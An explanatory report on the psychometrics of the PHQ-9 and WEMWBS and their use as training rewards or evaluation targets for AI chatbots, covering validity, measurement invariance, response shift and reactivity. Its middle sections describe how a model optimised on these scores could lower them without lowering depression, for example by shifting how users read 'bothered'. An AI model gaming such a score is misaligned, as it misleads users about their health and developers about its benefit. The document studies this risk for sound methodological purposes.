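# Clinical questionnaires as training and evaluation targets for AI: what psychometrics shows

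## The two questionnaires, and how an AI system comes to be optimised against them

The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) and the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-being Scale (WEMWBS) are short self-report questionnaires. Clinicians use the PHQ-9 to detect depression and grade its severity. Public health bodies use WEMWBS to track the mental well-being of whole populations. Both come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures states nobody can observe directly. Psychometricians call such a state, for example depression, a construct. They distinguish it from the score, for example 14 out of 27 on the PHQ-9.

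AI developers now use these scores too, mostly to show that a chatbot helped its users. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that developers should use validated self-report scales to train language models as well as evaluate them, so that they are guided by people's long-term well-being rather than short-term engagement. They mean scales that people complete about themselves after using a model. They think these scales are poorly suited to the separate practice of giving a questionnaire to the model to diagnose its "personality".

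Their proposal depends on whether a scale still measures what it measured in its validation studies once somebody adjusts a system to change the score. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on real people's PHQ-9 or WEMWBS scores and then checked the result with an independent measure. Much of the answer therefore has to be inferred from therapy research, schools and health services, where people have pursued scores for decades.

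### The PHQ-9

In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested the scale on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics. They wanted a form that a patient could complete alone and a doctor could review in about a minute. An educational grant from Pfizer paid for its development. The nine items are the nine criteria for depression in DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time. They include "little interest or pleasure in doing things", poor appetite or overeating, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of being better off dead. Patients mark how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, though some misread this instruction. Each answer is scored from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. A further question, not counted in the total, covers how hard the problems have made work, home life and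 getting along with people.

A questionnaire limited to the diagnostic criteria leaves out loneliness and anxiety, which a clinician may well want to know about. Kroenke and colleagues conceded this but replied that a scale that included those symptoms might be worse at distinguishing depression from general distress.

Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the lower limits of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The questionnaire's developers chose these cut-offs partly because they were easy for clinicians to remember, after checking that others gave much the same results. The cut-off of 10 has firmer support. A mental health professional who had not seen the scores interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone and diagnosed major depression in 41. Of those 41, 88% had scored 10 or more (the cut-off's sensitivity), and 88% of the other 539 had scored below 10 (its specificity).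 A later meta-analysis, cited in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, put both figures at 85%.

There is less agreement on how far a total must fall to count as improvement. The usual threshold is five points, based on the scale's measurement error. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* (2004), a study of 434 older patients in a treatment trial, set the smallest important difference at two standard errors of measurement, or five points. McMillan, Gilbody and Richards (2010), in *Defining successful treatment outcome in depression using the PHQ-9*, reached the same number with the reliable change index, a formula for the smallest change that chance alone would rarely produce. Their patients' scores had a standard deviation of 5.0 before treatment, and they took the scale's reliability as 0.89. The standard error of one score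 is then 5.0 × √(1 − 0.89), or about 1.66 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 times larger. Multiplying that by 1.96, to rule out all but 5% of chance differences, gives 4.6, which rounds up to five. England's public talking-therapy services use a threshold of six, also derived from this index.

A change of five or six points exceeds the noise, but patients may notice a smaller change or need a larger one to feel better. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,122 patients from two trials to estimate the fall at which a patient had an even chance of reporting feeling better. It averaged 3.7 points, but ranged from zero for people with hardly any symptoms to 14 points for the most severely depressed. *How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022)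 put the threshold at only 1.7 points for patients with moderate symptoms. Scores also fall in people who notice no difference. In the 2021 paper's trial of treatment-resistant depression, patients who said at the first follow-up that they felt the same had still dropped 2.2 points on average. An average fall of two points in a chatbot study with no comparison group is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot helped.

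### WEMWBS

WEMWBS is the younger scale and was designed for a different purpose. NHS Health Scotland commissioned it, and *The Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-being Scale (WEMWBS)* (Tennant, Hiller and colleagues, 2007) describes how an expert panel developed it from the Affectometer 2, a New Zealand questionnaire from the 1980s, with the help of nine focus groups. The panel wanted a survey instrument on which healthy people's scores would not cluster at the top of the range. It also wanted positive wording throughout, because negative questions can make participants in a well-being programme think it is for people with mental health problems.

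The Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-being Scale has 14 statements, such as "I've been feeling useful" and "I've been thinking clearly". People rate how often each was true of them over the past two weeks, from 1 ("none of the time") to 5 ("all of the time"), for a total between 14 and 70. In two Scottish surveys the median was 51, and the middle half of respondents scored between 45 and 56. Tennant and colleagues compared groups, but set no cut-off for poor well-being and didn't specify how large a change in score would be meaningful.

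WEMWBS scores are only partly the inverse of scores for mental ill-health. In the Scottish data, they had a correlation of −0.53 with a standard screening questionnaire for mental ill-health, so the two share a little over a quarter of their variance. The panel kept to ideas that the British public would recognise as part of mental well-being, and left out spirituality for that reason. Tennant and colleagues recommended the scale for monitoring populations and warned that its sensitivity to change needed to be established before anyone used it to judge interventions. But *To be well or not to be well*, a study of older Flemish adults, describes it as widely used to assess projects, programmes and policies.

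### What "validated" means

In psychometrics, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Papers often call a questionnaire "validated" as though validity were a permanent property of the questionnaire itself, but a new use needs its own supporting evidence. There are also several kinds of evidence, and good results of one kind do not guarantee good results of another.

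Reliability is consistency, and one index of it is Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the items agree more closely with one another. Alpha was 0.89 for the PHQ-9 in primary care and 0.91 for WEMWBS in the Scottish surveys. Another index is the correlation between two sittings, which was 0.84 for the PHQ-9 within 48 hours and, among students, 0.83 for WEMWBS after a week. This correlation varies with the people tested and the gap between sittings. *Test–retest stability, convergent validity, and sensitivity to change*, which used data from a trial with adolescents, found a WEMWBS correlation of 0.56 over the first six weeks and 0.08 between weeks 12 and 24, though some of that instability may be real change in the adolescents. A questionnaire can be highly reliable and still not measure what it is meant to measure.

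Factor structure is about whether the items rise and fall together closely enough for one total to make sense. Tennant and colleagues found that a single factor fitted WEMWBS. Some studies of the PHQ-9 also find one factor, but others find two, with bodily symptoms such as poor sleep and tiredness separating from low mood and self-blame. If there are two factors, a system optimised to lower the total could do so by improving sleep while mood stayed the same.

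The third kind of evidence, agreement with a diagnostic interview, supports using the PHQ-9 for screening, which means picking out people whom a clinician should see, but not for counting cases. In the interview sample of Kroenke and colleagues, 103 of the 580 patients scored 10 or more, and only 36 of those had major depression. Using the share above the cut-off as the rate of depression would have given two and a half times the actual rate. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (2020) found the same average ratio across many studies, and concluded that the error varies too much between studies for a statistical correction. The best cut-off also varies. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, it ranged from 3 to 18 across 100 studies, with a median of 10. Half of those studies had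 28 depressed patients or fewer, so chance probably explains much of the spread.

To track treatment, a questionnaire must be sensitive to change. Its total must fall when people recover and stay the same when they do not. Kroenke and colleagues had assessed each patient at essentially one point in time, and wrote that longitudinal studies would be needed to establish whether the PHQ-9 did this. The 2004 study of older patients provided much of that evidence by comparing changes in the PHQ-9 with independent diagnostic interviews over six months. Changes in the total separated patients who were still depressed from those in partial or full remission.

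McMillan and colleagues tested a stricter use, labelling individual patients as improved. Their main rule, which Kroenke and colleagues had proposed provisionally, required a final score of 9 or below and a fall of at least half. The rule agreed moderately with an interview, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In 17 of the 18 disagreements, the interviewer judged the patient improved but the rule did not classify them as improved, so the rule tended to understate improvement in an ordinary trial. Optimising against the score would probably push errors the other way, towards patients whose scores show recovery but who are still depressed at interview, although McMillan and colleagues did not test this.

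Even a new way of administering the questionnaire needs its own evidence. In *Psychometric Properties of a Chatbot Version of the PHQ-9* (Dosovitsky, Kim and Bunge, 2021), a chatbot called Tess gave the nine items to 3,895 people through Facebook Messenger. Reliability was 0.896, as high as for the paper version. The abstract reports good fit for a single-factor structure, but the results section describes the fit as poor on most of the indices. Nobody interviewed the participants, so the study doesn't show how well a chatbot PHQ-9 identifies depression.

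None of this evidence extends to optimisation. A validation study measures how scores relate to the construct among people whose scores are high or low for the usual reasons, such as illness, recovery, temperament or a bad fortnight. When developers adjust a system to lower PHQ-9 totals, they introduce a new reason for a low total. A study done beforehand cannot show whether the same relationship still holds.

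### Four uses of a score in AI work

A score becomes an optimisation target when developers use it to train a system, tune it or choose between its versions. How strongly they optimise for it depends on how many comparisons they make and how freely the system can change between them.

The pressure to optimise a questionnaire score is greatest when the score is a training reward. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model so that behaviour followed by a higher number, the reward, becomes more likely. If a developer made the reward equal to the fall in a user's PHQ-9 score, training would strengthen any conversational habit that lowers the score, including habits that do nothing for depression, even if nobody had anticipated them. Because the PHQ-9 covers two weeks, these rewards would be few and late. A developer might be tempted to use a second model that estimates the score from what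 the user writes, but Mitchell and colleagues caution that, without proper validation, such estimates are only weak approximations that hold in particular contexts. A model trained on them would be optimised for an estimate of the score, which is itself an indirect measure of depression.

With a tuning signal, people make the adjustments. A product team watches average WEMWBS scores while it rewrites the model's instructions, changes the timing of reminders or makes the tone warmer. It might try dozens of changes in a year, and staff can reject any that look like a trick. But the changes it keeps are those that raised the average, and their effects add up over time.

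Even choosing between finished versions can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a chatbot on 100 users each, and the users' PHQ-9 changes have a standard deviation of 5 points. Each version's average change then has a standard error of 0.5 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will look nearly 0.8 points better than it is. With a hundred versions, the overestimate is about 1.25 points. Retesting the winner on new users removes this bias.

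A fresh test does not get rid of everything. Write a version's average improvement as

S = C + B + e

where C is its real effect on depression, B is its effect on the answers alone, and e is luck in sampling users. If the three vary independently and normally across versions, the share of the winner's lead that one should expect to be real is

var(C) / (var(C) + var(B) + var(e)).

If the variances are equal, that share is a third. Testing on far more users shrinks e and raises the share to at most a half, because both B and C recur when new users fill in the same questionnaire. The developer needs a second measure of depression to separate B from C. Nobody knows how large B is for real chatbots, so the equal variances are only for illustration.

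A one-off evaluation after development has finished does not optimise the system against the questionnaire, as long as nobody acts on the result. If a team gets a disappointing PHQ-9 score, revises the model and runs the same evaluation again, it has started tuning the model to the questionnaire.

### How a score can move without the construct

Two well-known laws describe what tends to happen to numbers under this kind of pressure. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Both are rules of thumb that do not specify how fast the distortion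 happens or by what mechanism. Protecting a particular questionnaire requires knowing the mechanism, and there are four to consider.

Reactivity is a change in people's state or answers caused by measuring them. For example, many people's blood pressure rises when a doctor puts the cuff on, so the reading is higher than their pressure during the rest of the day.

Measurement invariance holds when people in the same underlying state give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to and whenever they answer. Without it, people's scores may differ only because they use the questionnaire differently. For example, two diners who enjoy a meal equally can rate it differently if one gives five stars to any meal without a fault and the other gives five stars only to the best meal of the year.

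Response shift occurs when a person's internal standards, priorities or understanding of a concept change, so that they give a different answer about the same state. A man who called his back pain "severe" in January may call it "mild" after a week on a hospital ward among people in far worse pain, though it hurts just as much. In data, this can show up as a loss of invariance between the two occasions, for which response shift is one specific explanation. It is difficult to handle because the man is not wrong, and he may even be better off for seeing his pain that way.

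Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than what they are supposed to represent. For example, a learner driver who practises only on the roads around the test centre may pass the test but struggle at an unfamiliar roundabout. Inflation comes from pursuing the score, which developers do deliberately when they train, tune or select a system on a questionnaire. The other three problems can distort even a one-off evaluation of a system that nobody has tuned.

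## Whether treatment changes what a score means

Therapists often try to change how patients judge their own lives, so therapy is a likely cause of response shift. Psychometricians try to separate this shift from a real change in depression by using a statistical model of how a patient's state produces their answers. They fit the model to answers from before and after treatment and check whether its parameters stayed the same.

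### The measurement model

For one item on one occasion, the model is

answer = intercept + loading × underlying state + error

or, in symbols,

x = τ + λη + ε

The state η is depression itself, which analysts infer from how the items rise and fall together. They usually set its average before treatment at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when depression rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the average answer of people whose depression is at 0. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a noisy neighbour for the sleep item.

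Because a PHQ-9 answer can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, many analysts replace each intercept with three thresholds. These are the points on an underlying continuous scale at which the answer moves up to the next option. Higher thresholds, like a lower intercept, mean that people give lower answers at the same level of depression.

With the subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after treatment, and depression at 0 beforehand, the average change in an item is

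(τ₂ − τ₁) + λ₂η₂

If neither the intercept nor the loading has changed, this reduces to λη₂, and the whole change reflects a change in depression. Otherwise, part of it comes from a change in how people answer that item.

### Four tests, and what each failure does

González-Blanch, Medrano and colleagues (2018), in *Factor structure and measurement invariance across various demographic groups and over time*, used the standard sequence of four tests, each adding a restriction to the one before. The loosest, configural invariance, requires the same items to belong to the same factors on both occasions. Suppose the nine PHQ-9 items form one factor before treatment and two afterwards. The two totals would then measure different things, so the difference between them would not be the change in any single quantity.

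Metric (or weak) invariance requires equal loadings. Without it, the same improvement changes the answer by a different amount. If the loading of the concentration item rises from 0.7 to 0.9, a patient who improves by one standard deviation drops 0.9 points on that item instead of 0.7. The exaggeration grows with the improvement, so the item overstates how far the most improved patients are ahead of the rest.

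Scalar (or strong) invariance also requires equal intercepts. When an item's intercept falls, everyone's answer to that item falls by the same amount, including the answers of people whose depression has not changed. This failure most directly threatens comparisons of average scores before and after treatment.

Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. If only this requirement fails, average change is unaffected in the simple model above, but the scores are noisier at one time than at the other. The five-point threshold for reliable change on the PHQ-9, for example, assumes that a score contains as much error after treatment as before it.

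Analysts judge each step by how much worse the model fits once they add the restriction. A chi-square test can detect very small differences in a large sample, so many analysts rely instead on the comparative fit index (CFI), which approaches 1 as fit improves. They accept the restriction if the CFI drops by no more than 0.01. The same data can fail the chi-square test and still meet the CFI criterion.

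### A worked example

The Spanish patients studied by González-Blanch and colleagues had an average PHQ-9 total of 13.39 at the start. Their item scores had standard deviations of about 1, and the standardised loadings ran from 0.54 to 0.77, so a rise of 0.7 points per standard deviation of depression is a reasonable round figure for every item. The rest of this example is invented.

Suppose treatment reduces depression by 0.6 standard deviations. Each item then falls by 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 points, and the total falls by 3.78. Suppose patients have also learned to judge themselves less harshly, which lowers the intercepts of three items by half a point each.

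| Items | Average before | Fall from lower depression | Fall from lower intercepts | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood, tiredness, feeling bad about oneself | 5.24 | 1.26 | 1.50 | 2.48 |
| The other six items | 8.15 | 2.52 | 0 | 5.63 |
| Total | 13.39 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 8.11 |

The total has fallen by 5.28 points, of which 28% comes from the shifted intercepts. An individual patient with these scores would pass the five-point threshold for reliable change only because of the shift. An analyst who assumed that the intercepts had not changed would estimate the improvement at 5.28 ÷ 6.3, or 0.84 standard deviations, which is 40% too large.

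A scalar test should catch this in a large enough sample, because three items have fallen by 0.92 points while six have fallen by only 0.42. But spread the same 1.5 points evenly, at 0.17 per item, and there is nothing left to catch. If every intercept falls by its loading times some constant c, the model becomes

x = (τ − λc) + λη + ε = τ + λ(η − c) + ε

which is exactly what a real fall of c in depression would produce. Jabrayilov, Emons and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample*, warned of this blind spot. They thought a uniform shift might seem unlikely but said that only further data could settle it. One approach they suggested is the "then-test", in which patients also rate, after treatment, how they were before it. That brings in errors of memory instead.

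### Three kinds of response shift

*Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* (Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) matched each of the three forms of response shift to a parameter of the model.

Recalibration is a change in the standard a person uses to choose among the answer options. Before therapy, a man counts any day with one bad hour as a day of low mood and ticks "nearly every day". Afterwards, he counts only days that were bad from morning to night, so he ticks "several days" for a similar fortnight. In the model, his changed standard appears as a lower intercept or as higher thresholds.

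Reprioritisation is a change in how much one aspect of what a questionnaire measures matters to the patient. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of patients on sick leave who attach little importance to poor concentration until they go back to work and find that they need to concentrate. The loading of the concentration item then rises.

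In reconceptualisation, the respondent's understanding of the concept itself changes. A woman who thought of her insomnia as a separate problem may come to see it as part of her depression. The pattern of loadings changes because an item starts or stops loading on the depression factor.

A change in a model parameter is weaker evidence of a psychological change than these labels suggest. A drug that mainly helps people sleep will lower scores on the sleep item by more than the general fall in depression predicts. The model's intercept for that item then falls, even though patients really are sleeping better and are judging their sleep by the same standard as before. To tell this apart from recalibration, researchers need information from outside the questionnaire, such as a record of hours slept.

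### Whether a shift is an error at all

Correcting for response shift may remove part of the change that therapy is meant to produce. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) trains patients to question their habitual interpretations of events, so, as Verdam and colleagues point out, a changed frame of reference can be a benefit of the treatment. Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues (2019), in *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect*, also note that people with major depression tend to interpret their experiences with a bias against themselves. If so, their answers after treatment may be more accurate than their earlier ones, and part of the apparent distortion is recovery.

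Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies*, accept that a changed view of a symptom can be a goal of therapy, but argue that it still undermines the use of total scores to compare treatments. For example, a drug and a course of therapy could both lower the PHQ-9 by five points, the drug through better sleep and appetite, and the therapy partly by changing how patients rate their symptoms. A patient choosing between them would want to know about this difference, but the total scores don't show it.

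Both sides are right about different items. In the PHQ-9 item on feeling bad about yourself, the patient's judgement is the symptom, so a kinder judgement is an improvement. Other items cover sleep and appetite, and a patient can become less bothered by a sleep problem that hasn't changed. Being less bothered may be a benefit, but it would be false to report that the patient's sleep had improved.

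### Studies of treated patients

The most favourable evidence for the PHQ-9 in ordinary care comes from the Spanish study. González-Blanch and colleagues recruited 836 patients with suspected anxiety, depression or somatic disorders at 22 primary care centres, and 218 of them answered again three months later. In between, these 218 received either usual care, mostly medication from their family doctor, or seven group sessions of CBT. Their PHQ-9 scores fell by 0.78 standard deviations (Hedges' g), and the scale passed all four tests by the CFI rule. The researchers concluded that the change in scores reflected a true change in depression.

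That conclusion is stronger than the reported results support. The chi-square tests rejected both scalar and strict invariance at p < .01. The published result for metric invariance contains an error, because it reports a p-value of .57 for a chi-square difference of 60.70 on 8 degrees of freedom, which would give a p-value far below .001. No version of these tests can rule out a shift shared by all nine items.

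Moehring, Guertler and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample*, got a different result with the PHQ-8, which omits the item on thoughts of death and self-harm. They used data from 588 hospital and general practice patients in trials of brief, computer-tailored messages about depression and drinking. The scale met even the strict standard from month 2 to month 12, but only configural invariance held when the researchers included the baseline. They had to free every baseline loading before the model fitted acceptably, so they could not attribute the failure to one or two items.

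Treatment is an unlikely explanation, because the same break appeared in the control group, which received no messages. Patients completed the baseline questionnaire on a tablet, about a two-week episode at any time in the past 12 months. They answered the later questionnaires by telephone, about an episode in the past two or six months. Moehring and colleagues also suggest that joining a study of depression had made people more aware of their symptoms. Selection may have contributed too, because only people who scored at least 10 could enter. Baseline totals therefore had a standard deviation of 3.8, compared with 5.0 or more at every later assessment. Excluding low scores weakens the correlations among items, on which the loadings depend. A developer who screens users in an app and follows them up by telephone could reproduce all of these problems without any treatment effect.

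Rosenström and colleagues had by far the largest sample, 2,218 patients with generalised anxiety disorder and 3,922 with depression. All were in guided internet therapy run by Helsinki University Hospital. The anxiety patients completed the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety scale, at every session. The depression patients completed the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), a longer self-report scale, at four sessions. Everyone worked through much the same online material, which should have made any shift it caused easier to detect.

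With so many patients, the chi-square tests rejected exact invariance at every step. The researchers then tested the opposite hypothesis, that the invariant model fitted badly, and rejected it for both questionnaires. Forcing the loadings and thresholds to stay equal barely changed the estimates of improvement. The usual model's assumption that anxiety and depression are normally distributed mattered more, because it did not describe these patients well by the end of therapy. That model estimated improvements of 1.39 standard deviations in anxiety and 1.23 in depression, compared with 1.07 and 1.02 from plain total scores. A sophisticated correction can therefore add error. Fewer than half of the patients were still answering at the last treatment session, and nobody knows how the others would have answered.

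Two Dutch studies of outpatients found specific shifts in how patients answered, but these had little effect on scores. Of 540 patients who had completed the Outcome Questionnaire-45, a general measure of distress and functioning, Jabrayilov and colleagues analysed the 450 with usable first and last scores. After excluding four items that fitted poorly, they found shifts in "I feel blue" and an item about doing badly at work or school. At the same level of distress, the expected answers to these items differed by at most 0.20 and 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Even if both maximums applied to the same patient, they would change the total score by less than half a point, while the average total fell by 8.5.

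Carlier and colleagues followed 206 outpatients for an average of 19 weeks, using 37 items of the Symptom Questionnaire-48. They found reconceptualisation in two items on suicidal thoughts and one on hopelessness, which had become more distinct from the other mood items after treatment. They also found reprioritisation in one item about bodily complaints and one about cognitive problems, but no recalibration. Allowing for the shifts changed the effect on mood only from 0.36 to 0.37 standard deviations. The reconceptualisation result is fragile because the mood items fitted the model poorly and those three items had loaded in the wrong direction even before treatment.

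Still, a small average effect can hide something a clinician needs to know. If suicidal thoughts separate from the other symptoms of low mood during treatment, as Carlier and colleagues suggest, a patient's mood score can improve while the suicidal thoughts remain.

*Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* (Keller, Holtmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent example of measurement invariance failing during treatment, using data from 224 inpatients aged 12 to 18 in a trial of bright light therapy. The chi-square test rejected equal loadings and thresholds on the revised BDI between admission and week 4, although the CFI fell by less than 0.01. Over the same four weeks, the correlation between the adolescents' own scores and the ratings of clinicians who did not know their treatment group rose from 0.40 to 0.72. Keller and colleagues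 suggest that the adolescents had begun to see their depression as one condition instead of a set of loosely related complaints.

Part of the explanation may be that only adolescents with at least moderate depression could enter the trial, so their scores were bunched together at admission and spread out as some recovered. Keller and colleagues think this cannot account for everything, because the correlation also rose among those who were still at least moderately depressed at week 4. However, the structure of the clinicians' scale changed even more than that of the BDI, and that change is hard to attribute to a new understanding of the illness, because the trained raters had not been through treatment for depression.

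### Comparing the arms of a trial

A study without a comparison group cannot show whether treatment caused a shift. The best-known work on this question is *Response shifts in mental health interventions* (Fokkema, Smits, Kelderman and Cuijpers, 2013). According to Verdam and colleagues, it used a trial with medical and psychotherapy groups and found substantial response shift in measures of depression, particularly after psychotherapy. Carlier and colleagues cite it as evidence that shifts are more likely with psychotherapy than with medication, as one would expect if talking about symptoms changes how people report them. Verdam and colleagues also describe a study of school students who received CBT from their counsellors, in which recalibration had inflated the apparent benefit. Neither study had an untreated control group.

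Verdam and colleagues reanalysed four randomised trials that had control groups. In the two insomnia trials, which they combined, 163 people had either completed an online CBT course or been in the control groups. The intercept of "difficulty staying asleep" fell after the course but not in the control groups. Accounting for this change reduced the estimated improvement in insomnia from 1.92 standard deviations to 1.75, about 9%. The effect on the item itself was much larger, at 0.75 standard deviations.

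Verdam and colleagues interpret this as recalibration, and one session of the course did address unhelpful thoughts about sleep. But another part restricted people's time in bed so that they would spend more of it asleep. The course may therefore have helped more with staying asleep than with people's other problems, and a change in an intercept is consistent with either explanation.

In the other two datasets, the control groups' answers shifted too. Among people with diabetes and depressive symptoms, low mood became less closely tied to overall depression both after online CBT and on the waiting list. Correcting for this slightly increased the CBT group's estimated improvement, from 1.51 to 1.58 standard deviations. Among cancer survivors, the items on the relation with God became more closely tied to personal meaning after group therapy and less closely tied in the control group. This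 had almost no effect on the estimated benefit. These analyses included only people who had completed enough of their treatment, which in the diabetes trial meant 54 of the 130 assigned to it.

A trial may still be able to compare its groups when the meaning of scores drifts over time in both arms. In *CBT-based Online Self-help Training to Reduce Fear and Distress After Cancer*, the loadings for fear of recurrence stayed stable over 24 months of follow-up, but the item intercepts changed. The analysts let the intercepts vary over time, compared the groups, and found no difference in how much their fear declined. Moehring and colleagues also found that the PHQ-8 worked the same way in both arms at 6 and 12 months, although baseline scores were not comparable with scores at either follow-up. The treated group's average fell from 13.9 to 10.4 by six months. Without the control group, which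 averaged 10.5 at that point, the drop would have looked like a clear success.

In these studies, shifts are common but usually account for a small part of the change in the total score. But none of the researchers examined a treatment repeatedly adjusted to lower the score.

### What "bothered by" means to patients

The PHQ-9 asks how often a problem has bothered the patient, not simply how often it occurred. Somebody can have a symptom every day and not mind it, so a score can shift even if the symptoms occur as often as before.

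*Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions* (Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues, December 2025) asked two groups of Americans to imagine oversleeping nearly every day for a week and being comfortable with it, and then to answer the item about sleeping too much. One group was a general sample of 503 people recruited online. The other was a clinical sample of 349 people with PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more, of whom 342 answered these questions. Under the instructions, the correct answer is 0 because the oversleeping does not bother them. Only 54.7% of the general sample and 15.5% of the clinical sample chose 0, while 40.0% and 75.1% chose 3, the maximum.

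Few people reported following the instructions in their real answers either. When the researchers asked how they had filled in the questionnaire earlier, 21.3% of the general sample and 11.7% of the clinical sample said they had gone mostly by how often the problems bothered them. The rest had gone by how often the problems occurred or had considered both. After thinking about the difference, only about as many (22.3% and 9.9%) said they would go by "bothered" in future.

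This could easily lead to a false improvement, though that is an inference and Panayiotou and colleagues did not observe it. Suppose a man sleeps too much nearly every day and marks 3 because he answers by frequency. He then spends two weeks talking to a chatbot that encourages him to accept his need for rest and often asks whether things are bothering him. At the next assessment he notices the word "bothered" and marks 0. He sleeps as much as before, but his PHQ-9 total has fallen by three points, more than half of the usual threshold for reliable change. If one user in ten changed their answer to one item in this way, the average total would fall by 0.3 points.

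The man's answer could also change because oversleeping used to bother him and no longer does. If he had been following the instructions all along, his 0 would be correct and the questionnaire would have worked as intended. The improvement is false if he switched from one reading of the item to the other between assessments. Both cases produce the same score, and distinguishing them would require asking how he understood the item or checking a record of his sleep.

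One finding counts against a large effect. After adjusting for age and gender, average PHQ-8 totals did not differ in either sample between people who answered by frequency and people who answered by "bothered". Perhaps the symptoms most people have often are also the ones that bother them. But this comparison was between different people at one time, so it does not show what happens when the same person switches from one interpretation to the other. Panayiotou and colleagues call for longitudinal studies.

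Invariance tests might not detect such a change. If only answers to the sleep item changed, that item's intercept would shift relative to the others. But "bothered" appears in the instructions to the whole questionnaire, so a new reading of the word could lower all nine answers at once. The closer those drops were to being proportional to the items' loadings, the more the result would look like recovery from depression.

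## How being questioned changes the answers

Questioning people can change their answers even when nobody treats them. Answering questions about mood may alter the mood itself, or only the way people report it. The answer may also depend on who is asking, because people want to seem well or to please. The difference matters to a chatbot developer because users benefit if regular questions make them less depressed, but not if they only report their symptoms differently. Even when the benefit is real, some of it comes from the questionnaire rather than the chatbot.

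### Changes in the person

Two British research funders commissioned the MERIT project because they considered bias from people's reactions to being measured a key area of uncertainty, according to its protocol, *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*. They found the most convincing evidence for two effects. Asking people about a behaviour changes that behaviour slightly, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. People also walk more when they wear a pedometer, particularly if they can read the step count. Sealed pedometers that researchers described as "posture monitors" had no such effect, which suggests that people walk more because they are monitoring themselves.

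Measurement can also make people feel worse. In randomised studies, people who completed questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who did not.

None of this shows that the PHQ-9 relieves or worsens depression. French and colleagues think the bias is often small enough to ignore. But their warning signs fit a typical mental health app quite well: repeated self-reports, a short follow-up, scores that participants see immediately, and an intervention that involves self-monitoring.

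### First reports that run high

The best-studied change in reporting is initial elevation, in which people report more distress the first time they answer a set of questions than they do later. Scores can also fall because people recover, so Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, randomised when people started answering. This let them compare, on the same day, people answering for the first time with people who had answered before.

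One of their four experiments followed law graduates through the weeks around the bar exam. Most kept a diary for 44 days, while others gave their first report on a later day. A week after the exam, graduates reporting for the first time rated their morning anxiety 0.84 standard deviations higher than the diary keepers did. Only 23 graduates gave their first report that day, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The diary keepers' own morning anxiety had fallen by 0.47 standard deviations over their first week, even though the approaching exam should have raised it. Both results suggest that the first answers were too high, rather than the later ones too low.

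The effect was smaller in an experiment with 870 college students, who answered every two months. First reports of their own mental distress were 0.29 standard deviations higher, and first reports of a roommate's distress were 0.13 higher. Shrout and colleagues took the roommate result as evidence that answering the questions had not reduced distress, since rating a roommate should not affect how the roommate feels.

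Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, were not convinced, because people project their own feelings onto others. They ran three larger online experiments with 5,285 participants in total. In the first, newcomers scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on anxious mood than people who had answered the same questions the day before. In the second, the experienced group had answered a survey without the anxiety questions the day before, and newcomers did not score higher. If taking a survey had calmed people, the experienced group should have been less anxious here too. More likely, people answer less extremely once they know the particular questions.

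The third experiment used the PHQ-8. Newcomers averaged 9.17 and people who had completed it two weeks earlier averaged 8.47, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. The article describes the items as scored from 0 to 4 instead of the usual 0 to 3, so the raw difference may not carry over to the standard form. If the standard form had a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference would be about 0.65 points. That is far below the threshold for reliable change in one patient, but it would be about a third of an average two-point fall in a chatbot study with no comparison group.

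Elevation is weaker for positive feelings. In the first online experiment, it was 0.04 standard deviations for vigour and 0.13 for a broader scale of positive mood. WEMWBS, which has 14 positive statements, should therefore be less affected than the PHQ-9, although neither team tested this. Any elevation in the first WEMWBS score would make a product look worse at follow-up, whereas elevation in the first PHQ-9 score makes it look better.

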